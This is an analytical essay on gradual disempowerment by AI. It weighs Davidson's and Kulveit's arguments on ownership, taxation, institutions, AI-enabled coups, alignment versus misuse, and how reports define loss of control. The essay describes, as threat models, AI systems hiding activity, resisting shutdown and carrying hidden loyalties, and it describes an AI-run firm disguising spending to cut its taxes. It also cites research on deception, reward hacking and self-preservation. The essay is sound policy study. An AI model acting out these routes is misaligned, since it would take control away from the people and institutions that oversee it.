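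Ownership of shares in American companies gives a rough idea of who these owners would be. The Federal Reserve estimates that in 2024 the wealthiest 1% of households owned about 50% of shares and mutual funds, the next 9% owned about 37%, the next 40% about 12%, and the poorer half about 1%.

Imagine a country of 100 households with the same pattern of ownership. It produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. Every household earns the same wage. AI then takes over all the work, and workers' share falls to zero while output stays at 100. The last column shows what happens if the government taxes all income at 50% and divides the proceeds equally.

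| Households | Income before | After, without tax | After, with tax and equal payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1 | 20.6 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Next 9 | 20.2 | 37 | 23 |
| Next 40 | 28.8 | 12 | 26 |
| Poorer 50 | 30.4 | 1 | 25.5 |

People receive all 100 units in every column, which is Davidson's point. But without the tax, the poorer half's income falls by 97%, and output would have to grow about thirtyfold to restore it, compared with 20% with the tax. Davidson accepts that automation would strongly concentrate economic power, and denies only that it would take that power away from everyone.

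The example exaggerates how much the poorer half has to lose, because actual wages are unequal. The ownership figures also leave out most workplace pensions, which are more widely held. But a few founders and early investors may own a much larger share of the leading AI companies than the wealthiest households own of companies in general.

### Could AI systems keep the money?

If AI systems could earn and keep wages, some of the income might go to them instead of to people. Davidson thinks competition would prevent AI systems from saving much. Suppose an AI bookkeeper charges 10 a day and runs on computers that cost 2 a day to rent. Anyone can rent another computer, run a second copy and charge 9. The price keeps falling until it is close to 2, and each copy earns just enough to cover the rent. Davidson calls this process Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population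 growth keeps wages near subsistence. If computers became scarce, their rent would rise, but the extra money would go to their owners.

One participant objected that, by the same reasoning, monkeys would have had nothing to fear from human domination of the economy, because people would multiply until they lived at subsistence level. Davidson answered that nobody in the human economy produces goods for monkeys, whereas companies would still produce things for human owners, who would still have money to spend.

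The participant also pointed out that some corporations, despite competition, earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size. AI systems might do the same. Davidson conceded that AI systems' wages probably wouldn't fall to their running costs, though he expected them to come close. He added that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned above running costs at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

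Such a tax might be hard to collect, because an AI-run organisation could blur the line between what it spends on producing goods and what it spends on itself. Suppose it takes in 100 and has real costs of 60. Its profit is 40, so a 50% tax should raise 20. If it also spends 35 on a computing centre that serves no customer, and records this as investment, its reported profit falls to 5 and the tax raises 2.5. Davidson found this an interesting way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer, and noted that it could happen even if nobody paid them wages.

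But the human owners would lose money along with the tax office, and an AI that was intent-aligned with them wouldn't build the computing centre unless they wanted it. The trick therefore works only if the AI is misaligned with its owners or the company has no human owners, which is why the co-author's prediction about AI rights matters. Davidson would want a human to ultimately own every AI-run company, at least until there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

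### What ownership depends on

Shares and tax payments have value only if a state enforces them. Kulveit replied to Davidson that people in Britain or America tend to see property rights as very stable, and that automation would make everyone depend on the state more. Davidson asked why it would, since property already depends completely on the state.

The reply was that workers can recover from a theft because they still have wages. Before automation, a household in the poorer half of the imagined country gets about 1% of its income from shares, so it would hardly notice if the state confiscated them. After automation, it gets 98% of its income from the government's payment and has no wages to fall back on if the payment stops.

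Davidson proposes that the government tax AI and give everyone money that they must by law invest, spending only the yearly return. If this spread half of the country's shares equally, households would have the same incomes as in the last column of the table, but the government wouldn't have to vote for the payments every year. It would still have to enforce the new owners' rights, which may be politically easier than keeping up a benefit. A government can quietly trim a benefit in its budget, but seizing everyone's shares would also alarm the rich. Citizens would probably have to win this arrangement while the state still needed them.

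Rich owners depend on the state too. A president with an automated army could take an heiress's shares as easily as a pensioner's. This would change who was in the small group in power, but the group would still be human.

Many people can't buy shares in the most valuable companies. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Even if such a company later sells shares to the public, it can do most of its growing first. If its value grows a hundredfold while it is private and then doubles on the stock market, its founders have multiplied their money by 200 and ordinary investors by 2. Kulveit also raised the concern that index funds may not capture the gains from a radically changing economy.

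Another participant asked how any of this would help AI systems, since the law bars them from such investments at least as strictly as it bars people. The co-author thought that AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves quickly and build on their advantage. But the people inside it would also have AI and could expand just as fast. The participant concluded that restrictions on investment favour the humans who are allowed to invest over AI systems and all other humans. That seems right, so this reply to Davidson mostly supports him.

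### Who decides what the owners want?

Wealthy owners could still lose control if someone else shaped their wishes. Davidson expects their wealth to protect them because, even if AI produces most culture, people with money will decide which of it sells. He also thinks people exploited by AI will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will imitate those who flourish.

Kulveit thinks this argument relies too much on economics, which usually takes people's preferences as given. Culture forms those preferences, so whoever produces most of it helps determine what customers demand. His example is anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with hardly any money. He says they influence right-wing debate in America and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture.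 The co-author doubted that this would help much, because people already publish clickbait for money, and companies owned by shareholders would compete to produce the most effective clickbait.

Some French aristocrats read writers who argued against their privileges and came to agree with them. A participant in the discussion compared them to people who might let AI persuade them to give up power, but thought it important that AI would make witty writing cheap. The French court put up with Voltaire because none of its flatterers was as witty. With AI, even if supporters of AI rule paid for 99% of what it wrote and opponents for only 1%, the opponents could probably afford material about as entertaining, and people could choose the message they preferred.

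This makes it less likely that AI would persuade every owner to give up control. The risk is greater for owners who enjoy flattery, since an AI could assure them that everything was going well.

Everyone else's fate would depend on what the owners wanted. In another reply to Davidson, a critic accepted that oligarchs could easily afford to keep humanity alive, but expected them to prefer some alternative, such as replacing people with a simulation of humanity's finest moments or making everyone live as software to save money. Davidson thought the critic underestimated how cheaply a rich economy could support everyone alive today, even if each person had up to eight children. He expected that stricter limits would be needed only later.

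The co-author observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. He thinks this is because they needed those citizens' work, so the precedent may not hold if AI can do that work instead.

### Formal power and real power

Davidson argues that shareholders, presidents and chief executives would keep control because the law gives it to them. Kulveit asks why this formal power would still bring real power. Much is done in Britain in the name of the King, who decides almost none of it. Kulveit's main example is the tax authority, which still bears the King's title.

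The objection to this example was that British kings lost their power through revolt and the threat of it. The same participant pointed out that the pattern continued long after the English kings who lost their thrones. When the British crown imposed unpopular taxes in America, the colonies fought a war and won independence. Louis XVI defied his assembly in France and was executed. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a traditional AI takeover, in which AI systems conquer a few countries and the others then surrender peacefully.

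Another participant explained this differently. Medieval kings claimed complete power, but ruled only with the support of rich landowners, who could remove them. The landowners put up with a king because he could settle their disputes without much bloodshed. When later kings came closer to having the power they had always claimed, the landowners no longer had this reason to support them.

Both explanations assume that a ruler depends on people who can refuse to obey. An AI that is intent-aligned with the ruler doesn't refuse, so it could give a president or a king more of the power that the constitution formally grants. The history of the crown supports Davidson in this respect, since Charles I might have kept his throne if he had had an army of machines that obeyed him.

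Kulveit claims more broadly that leaders already serve their institutions. A prime minister receives status and influence, and in return does what the government needs. He thinks this bargain is mostly unconscious, so that she sincerely believes the institution's interests are the right ones. Greenblatt accepted that institutions work badly, but said this mostly wastes power or moves it from some people to others. David Krueger disagreed. He thinks bureaucracies and automated decision systems already hold power that no person holds, and that people had to deal with stupid automated systems well before modern AI.

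Today, institutions constrain their leaders mainly through other people. A leader's party can replace her, and her officials can delay her plans or leak them to a newspaper. If AI takes over the officials' work, this constraint may disappear or become much tighter, depending on whose orders the AI follows.

### Loyal to the office or to its holder?

Suppose a president loses an election in November and must leave office in January. An AI loyal to him personally would still obey him in February, while an AI loyal to the office would obey his successor once she took the oath. If the old president claimed that the count was fraudulent, the AI loyal to the office would need a rule about whose verdict to accept, perhaps the supreme court's. Loyalty to an office therefore means following a set of procedures and accepting certain people's interpretation of them.

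Somebody has to train the AI to do this, and somebody has to be able to change its instructions later. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't adjust an AI that bypassed them. A president who can change the instructions alone could do that, but he could also make an AI that is loyal to the office loyal to himself instead. If nobody can change the instructions, the state may end up with no human in charge, as Kulveit fears.

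A government could try to avoid both outcomes by dividing the authority. For example, it could require any two of the president, the legislature and the supreme court to approve a change. That would keep humans in control without giving control to any single person. The government would also need inspectors who could check that the AI followed these rules and that its developer had not hidden a different loyalty in it.

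Divided authority can fail too. In the online discussion, a co-author of the paper imagined a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI in its own operations. Some officials want the AI to care about world peace and others want it to put their country first, so its instructions are confused. Rival factions keep rewriting them, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of some part of the government while everybody else permanently loses influence. No faction intended this result, but the factions could still edit the AI, so it is not clear that they would have lost control as well.

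### Neglect and seizure

Power could pass to a few people because rulers stopped needing everyone else, or because somebody used AI to seize it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is about the first route, in which AI removes the incentive for states and companies to care about ordinary people. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago argued that only very rich organisations can afford to develop such AI, so a few of them, mainly the AI laboratories, would have control.

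On the Limitless Podcast, Drago defined the curse as a set of incentives and said it doesn't guarantee that the powerful will stop caring. In *The Intelligence Curse*, he and Laine argue that the bad outcome isn't inevitable. They want to develop technology that keeps people economically relevant and to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentives change.

Davidson and his co-authors analyse the second route in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup would otherwise need. For example, a head of state could openly deploy military AI that obeyed only him. A developer could secretly build a loyalty to itself into systems it sold to the army. Or the leaders of an AI company could have exclusive access to a system superb at hacking and strategy.

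Whether a few people gain power through neglect or through a coup, the AI may be perfectly intent-aligned with them, though not with the citizens. The routes differ mainly in how power moves. Neglect requires no plot and can be legal. For example, a government might let its schools decay for thirty years because nobody in it had much reason to repair them. A coup could succeed in a weekend, and it would probably leave fewer people in charge. It could leave power with one man and his friends, whereas neglect might leave it with every large shareholder in the country. Davidson considers coups more worrying for this reason.

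The distinction may be less clear in practice than in theory. The paper's co-author remarked that if change is slow, it becomes hard to tell a selfish grab for power from an effort to grow fast enough to survive the competition. He asked whether founding a company or a political party would count as a power grab. Each outcome can also lead to the other. If a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes or military service, its leader has less to fear from them when cancelling an election, and a leader who has seized power can neglect citizens without worrying about the next election.

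The winners might also fail to agree with each other. Davidson expects a small group to cooperate easily, but Krueger's side of the discussion pointed out that there is usually no obviously correct way to divide the gains. If two rulers could share 10 units by ending an arms race, one might demand 7 because he has the larger army while the other insists on 5. Either division would leave both better off than no deal, but they might still keep racing.

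### Why better alignment could make this worse

A general who wants to use AI in a coup needs the AI to do what he says. If it pursued some other goal, he couldn't rely on it to carry out a complicated plan. The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment research may therefore reduce the danger of an AI takeover while increasing the danger that people will use AI to dominate others.

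The argument depends on whose goals the AI serves, a group called the *alignment target*. If the target is an interior ministry, the AI gives weight to people outside the ministry only as far as the ministry does. If the target includes everyone whose interests matter morally, the AI gives weight to all of them, so alignment does not by definition make misuse more likely. On this argument, a trade-off between alignment and preventing misuse may arise in practice but is not inevitable.

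Some researchers think control is likely to pass to a few people, because present methods can train an AI toward almost any goal. Training an AI on people's choices between its answers, for example, would work just as well if those people preferred answers that helped a dictator. Someone with full access to a system can also retrain it to replace the goals its developers chose. Researchers who invented a related method acknowledged that it made harmful systems easier to train.

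The danger also depends on whether an AI adapts as its principal's wishes change. Suppose developers align a police AI with a minister who wants to catch burglars and respect elections. Two years later, he decides to arrest the opposition. If the alignment is *static*, the AI keeps his original goals, and he can't easily use it for the arrests. If it is *dynamic*, the AI adopts his new goals. Dynamic alignment is more useful and less likely to turn into misalignment over time, but it is much better suited to a coup.

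Corrigibility has a similar drawback. An AI that lets people redirect it will also let the wrong people redirect it if they get hold of the controls. Developers could instead build an AI that resists misuse, and a very capable one might do this well. But it would have to disobey some of its users, who may not want to pay for an assistant that argues with them. If it misjudged what counts as misuse, it might also resist people trying to correct it.

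Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their conclusion is speculative and that they examined only a few alignment methods. They also identify measures that could reduce both dangers, such as independent risk assessments and less racing between developers. Publishing powerful models for anyone to download would stop a few companies from monopolising them, but it would also give more people the means to misuse them.

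If someone used AI to take over a country and the AI then handed him the power, that would be evidence that alignment had worked. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks that a person who attempts this would probably also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. A general who was wrong about his AI's loyalty could remove every human who might have stopped it and then find that it would not obey him.

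## What changes in practice if this is treated as a separate risk?

A country needs laws about who may command military AI if it wants to stop a general from using a loyal AI in a coup. It also needs alignment research and containment methods to stop a disloyal AI from betraying the general. Different people would do these two kinds of work, so it matters how governments, companies and scholars classify the risks. Several of their classifications already list the gradual loss of human influence separately, but most of the documents that do so then discuss something else.

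### Where current classifications draw the line

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In *active* loss of control, the systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking their output. The city council with its AI-written budget is a passive case. The report concentrates on active loss of control and acknowledges that there had been especially little research on the passive kind.

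A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers only active loss of control under that heading. For passive loss of control, a footnote refers readers to a section on personal autonomy, which covers declining skills, overreliance on AI and attachment to chatbots. That section mentions that harms to individuals might accumulate across economic, political and social systems, but calls this "highly speculative".

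Human disempowerment fits awkwardly under personal autonomy. A worker whose employer replaces her with AI loses influence over the economy even if she has never used a chatbot and thinks as clearly as ever.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by the countermeasures they require into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In this scheme, an AI is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, which includes active loss of control. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. The paper leaves structural risks out of its plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily provide.

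A risk can be structural in DeepMind's sense and still depend on misalignment in Davidson's, because DeepMind's definition concerns fixing one system, while Davidson's claim is about what would happen if AI systems in general were aligned. Suppose twenty companies sell AI that runs factories, and every system neglects safety rules that nobody checks, because this makes it cheaper. The harm is structural because customers would switch to the other nineteen if one company fixed its system, but it would stop if all twenty companies fixed theirs.

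Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates catastrophes by how they unfold. A *decisive* catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing power. In an *accumulative* one, smaller harms, usually called social or ethical risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold. This distinction doesn't settle whether AI has to be misaligned, since the slow failure Christiano described involves misaligned AI from the start. Kasirzadeh also expects some event to trigger a collapse, whereas the city could lose control of its budget without a collapse.

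Broader surveys divide disempowerment among several categories. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic documents and sorts the risks they describe into 13 categories. It puts misalignment under "control" and has separate categories for power, democracy, the economy and irreversible change. Gradual disempowerment would involve at least four of these. The taxonomy allows that risks may amplify one another, but a government that assigned each category to a different department could easily miss these interactions.

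Legal definitions tend to focus on individual AI systems. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment as one possible source. The pension fund whose trustees could switch off their AI, but couldn't then pay any pensions, might not meet this definition. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control. But an incident happens at a particular time, and nobody could name the day the council lost control of its budget. *The Loss of Control Playbook* also finds that the field has no common, clear definition of loss of control.

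### A wide definition and a narrow one

Chin and colleagues try to build a definition from what people want to achieve. To be in control, people must be able to set and change their goals, find out what is happening, decide what to do and act on it. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of any system they rely on must have goals that fit well enough with their own.

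A town that wants to keep its people fed could lose control in any of four ways. Its residents might be unable to agree on what to do. AI-generated rumours might make it impossible to tell which shops had run out of food. The town might have too few lorries when a bridge closes. Its supermarkets might use AI that sends food wherever prices are highest. Only the supermarket case involves misaligned goals, and none of the four requires an AI to gain control of the town.

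This is a good reason not to equate loss of control with AI takeover. But Chin's group say their definition is so wide that people have long been able to lose control in this sense. The definition doesn't show that everybody could permanently lose control while AI systems stayed aligned, and Davidson doubts that this could happen. He could even use part of the definition, because it doesn't require people to control AI directly, and he thinks a handover to aligned AI could increase people's effective control over their situation. An irrevocable handover would still count as a loss of control under the definition if people could no longer change the goals.

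The evidence review by Uuk and colleagues defines loss of control much more narrowly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It covers eight properties that could contribute to this. Three of its authors independently rated whether each study really measured a property, covered it fully and would apply outside the laboratory. Besides strategic deception and reward hacking, they rated agency, persuasion, self-preservation and a tendency to learn the wrong goal from training "weakly plausible". They rated AI's ability to copy itself "speculative", because the two studies of it had conflicting results.

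A regulator guided by this review would look for AI that deceives people or protects itself, and would find nothing wrong with an honest AI budget system that nobody could replace. Uuk's group do warn that evidence for risks with complicated causes may look weaker than evidence for simpler ones, even if the danger is similar, and they want regulators to allow for this. The warning seems to apply even more to gradual disempowerment, since researchers can test an AI system in a laboratory, but not how a country will act when it no longer needs its workers.

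### Measuring and limiting AI's influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose four groups of remedies but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The example of a bank that lets AI decide who gets a loan can show what each group would add. In this example, an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants (intent alignment). The lending system's principal is the bank.

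The first group of changes measures how much influence people still have. Kulveit and colleagues would record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how much AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track how much of popular culture AI produces and how complicated laws have become, as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them. The bank might report that AI decided 95% of its loans and that staff overturned one decision in 500. So few reversals could mean that the AI decided well or that staff had stopped checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a more direct check, "reliance drills", which organisations can use to find out whether staff rely too much on AI.

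Measurement would still help if the AI were misaligned, because it would show how much damage the AI could do, but the bank would need records that the AI couldn't falsify. Measurement would also be necessary if the AI were aligned. An aligned AI would answer the bank's directors truthfully, but nobody would have asked it how much of the country's lending people still controlled.

A second group of remedies limits what AI may do. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax AI revenues to pay for human participation. Some of these limits would also help against misaligned AI. If the lending system can't own anything or move money by itself, it has fewer ways to gain power. Shah and colleagues recommend similar restrictions on access, treating an AI like an employee who might be disloyal.

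It is much less clear that a person should have to approve each loan. A critic can reasonably object that keeping people in the decision process doesn't help against misaligned AI, because an AI that understands the applications better than the loan officer does can choose what to show her. Shah's group expect supervision to become harder as AI becomes more capable than its overseers, so they would use AI to help people supervise very powerful systems. People can be poor overseers even of simple systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if this took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

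I think the complaint is right about AI takeover but overlooks another purpose of the rule. If a loan isn't valid without an officer's signature, the bank still needs its officers, and they can refuse to sign. Even officers who couldn't judge the AI's work would keep some of the leverage that makes institutions serve people. This helps only while the state enforces the rule and the AI obeys it.

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that many of these proposals try to stop AI from replacing people. He thinks preventing replacement would very likely be harmful once there was strong evidence that AI was deeply aligned. Alignment would remove much of the reason to keep AI from managing assets, because an aligned AI would use them on behalf of the people it served. But the bank's owners would still not need loan officers, so alignment would not restore the officers' leverage.

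Kulveit's group expects such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more a company gains by getting around it. For example, the bank could keep one officer who signs 3,000 loans a day without reading them. And if only some countries accept the cost, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least power.

### Strengthening people and aligning whole systems

The third group of remedies would give people more influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can understand, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. They also suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. If the bank turned down a loan, the applicant's delegate could challenge the decision within seconds.

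A misaligned delegate could make things worse, because it would speak for the applicant while pursuing something else, and she might stop paying attention herself. Laws that people can understand would be more useful in that case, since they make it easier to notice when something is wrong. If alignment succeeded, people could trust their delegates, but somebody would still have to provide them and make the bank listen. Davidson, who comes close to this proposal, thinks many problems of political oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests.

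Kulveit's group doubts that direct democracy would satisfy people better in the long run, since it might leave the state more exposed to a culture that AI had already distorted. Their fourth proposal is therefore "ecosystem alignment", which is research into how whole systems of people and AI could preserve human values and agency. They say there is no compelling vision of such a system yet. For lending, researchers would have to consider what borrowers, savers and future generations should get from the banks, and who should be able to change the rules.

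A well-designed system might tolerate a few misaligned AIs, as banking survives some dishonest bankers, but it would probably fail if most were misaligned. Whether solving alignment would make this research unnecessary depends on what alignment means. If it means that each AI tries to do what its own principal wants, the bank's AI and the borrowers' delegates will still have conflicting instructions. If it means doing what humanity as a whole would want, solving alignment already includes settling those conflicts.

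The two kinds of work can also support each other. Shah and colleagues point out that methods for aligning a model with any chosen target would let governments regulate AI using standards that are hard to define precisely. For example, a law could then require lending systems to treat borrowers fairly without spelling out every case.

### Can the response wait?

Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until people can see it happening and use better AI to respond. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an AI takeover or a coup is more urgent, because it may be too late to respond once the danger is obvious, and powerful AI systems or people will resist the response. He thinks that if a slow process threatened everyone, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it.

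Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that as people lose influence, they may also lose the usual ways of correcting problems, and that the process may cause harms that are hard to recognise in advance. If the bank dismissed its loan officers and discovered a problem ten years later, it might find nobody able to train new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small loss of this kind. Three months after clinicians began using AI, they were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. That is only one study, and the clinicians might regain the skill with practice.

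The invented example below shows why the speed of this erosion matters. In it, people's chance of stopping the process equals the share of experts who recognise the problem times the leverage people still have.

| Decade | Experts who recognise the problem | Leverage left, fast erosion | Chance of success | Leverage left, slow erosion | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
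| 2 | 40% | 80% | 32% | 90% | 36% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 28% | 80% | 56% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 67% |

If erosion is fast, people would do best to act in the second decade, when most experts still don't see a problem. If it is slow, Davidson is right that they can wait for better evidence. Neither side has measured how fast it is.

Even on Davidson's view, some of the work can't wait. People can only respond to a slow change if somebody is tracking it, and they may not be able to work out later how much influence they had in 2026. Davidson also agrees that the problem will deserve attention while it is happening. A co-author of the paper by Kulveit's group thinks it is already happening, and gives the AI arms race as an example, so the two partly disagree about whether it is time to respond.

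### How likely do the participants think it is?

The published estimates are personal judgements, and they measure different things. Davidson's factor of ten, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is only a ratio. For example, someone who put the chance of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment at 20% would put the chance of all humans losing power despite solved alignment at 2%.

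Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's estimate of an additional 50% chance of extinction. He placed 40 of those percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. His earlier estimate of 10% or more for production webs comes from a different year and a different argument. Neither estimate assumes that alignment is solved, so they can't be compared directly with Davidson's ratio.

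One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that Davidson's standard was too strict, because a risk can deserve attention even if it is less likely than an AI takeover. Davidson accepted the point and qualified his summary.

Even if Davidson's ratio is right, it isn't enough to decide what a researcher should work on. Suppose that 1,000 people work on misalignment and 20 on gradual disempowerment, and that the benefit of one more researcher is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number already working on it. If gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely but equally bad, the next researcher would do five times as much good there as on misalignment. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion would change if gradual disempowerment were much harder to make progress on. Davidson's estimate is a better argument for spending less in total on gradual disempowerment than for spending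 nothing on it.

### Four scenarios compared

The table below again uses "aligned" to mean intent-aligned with a principal. The remedies listed address the main cause and may not be enough by themselves. For rule by a few, *Misalignment or misuse?* emphasizes good governance, because making AI more obedient could also help the people who misuse it.

| Scenario | Main cause | Who holds control at the end | Which remedy works |
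|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI seeks power | AI systems | Better alignment, with monitoring and limits on access in case it fails |
| Partial misalignment | AI pursues what people can check, and competition rewards its use | AI systems in practice, unless people can agree to take control back and manage without them | Better alignment, if the better systems can compete; independent measurement |
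| Forced handover | Keeping or checking control puts people at a disadvantage, even if their AI is aligned | AI systems that people can no longer afford to overrule | Rules that bind all competitors; cheaper ways to verify that AI is aligned |
| Rule by a few | Aligned AI serves owners or rulers who no longer need other people | A small group of people | Divided authority over AI, wider ownership and stronger democratic institutions |
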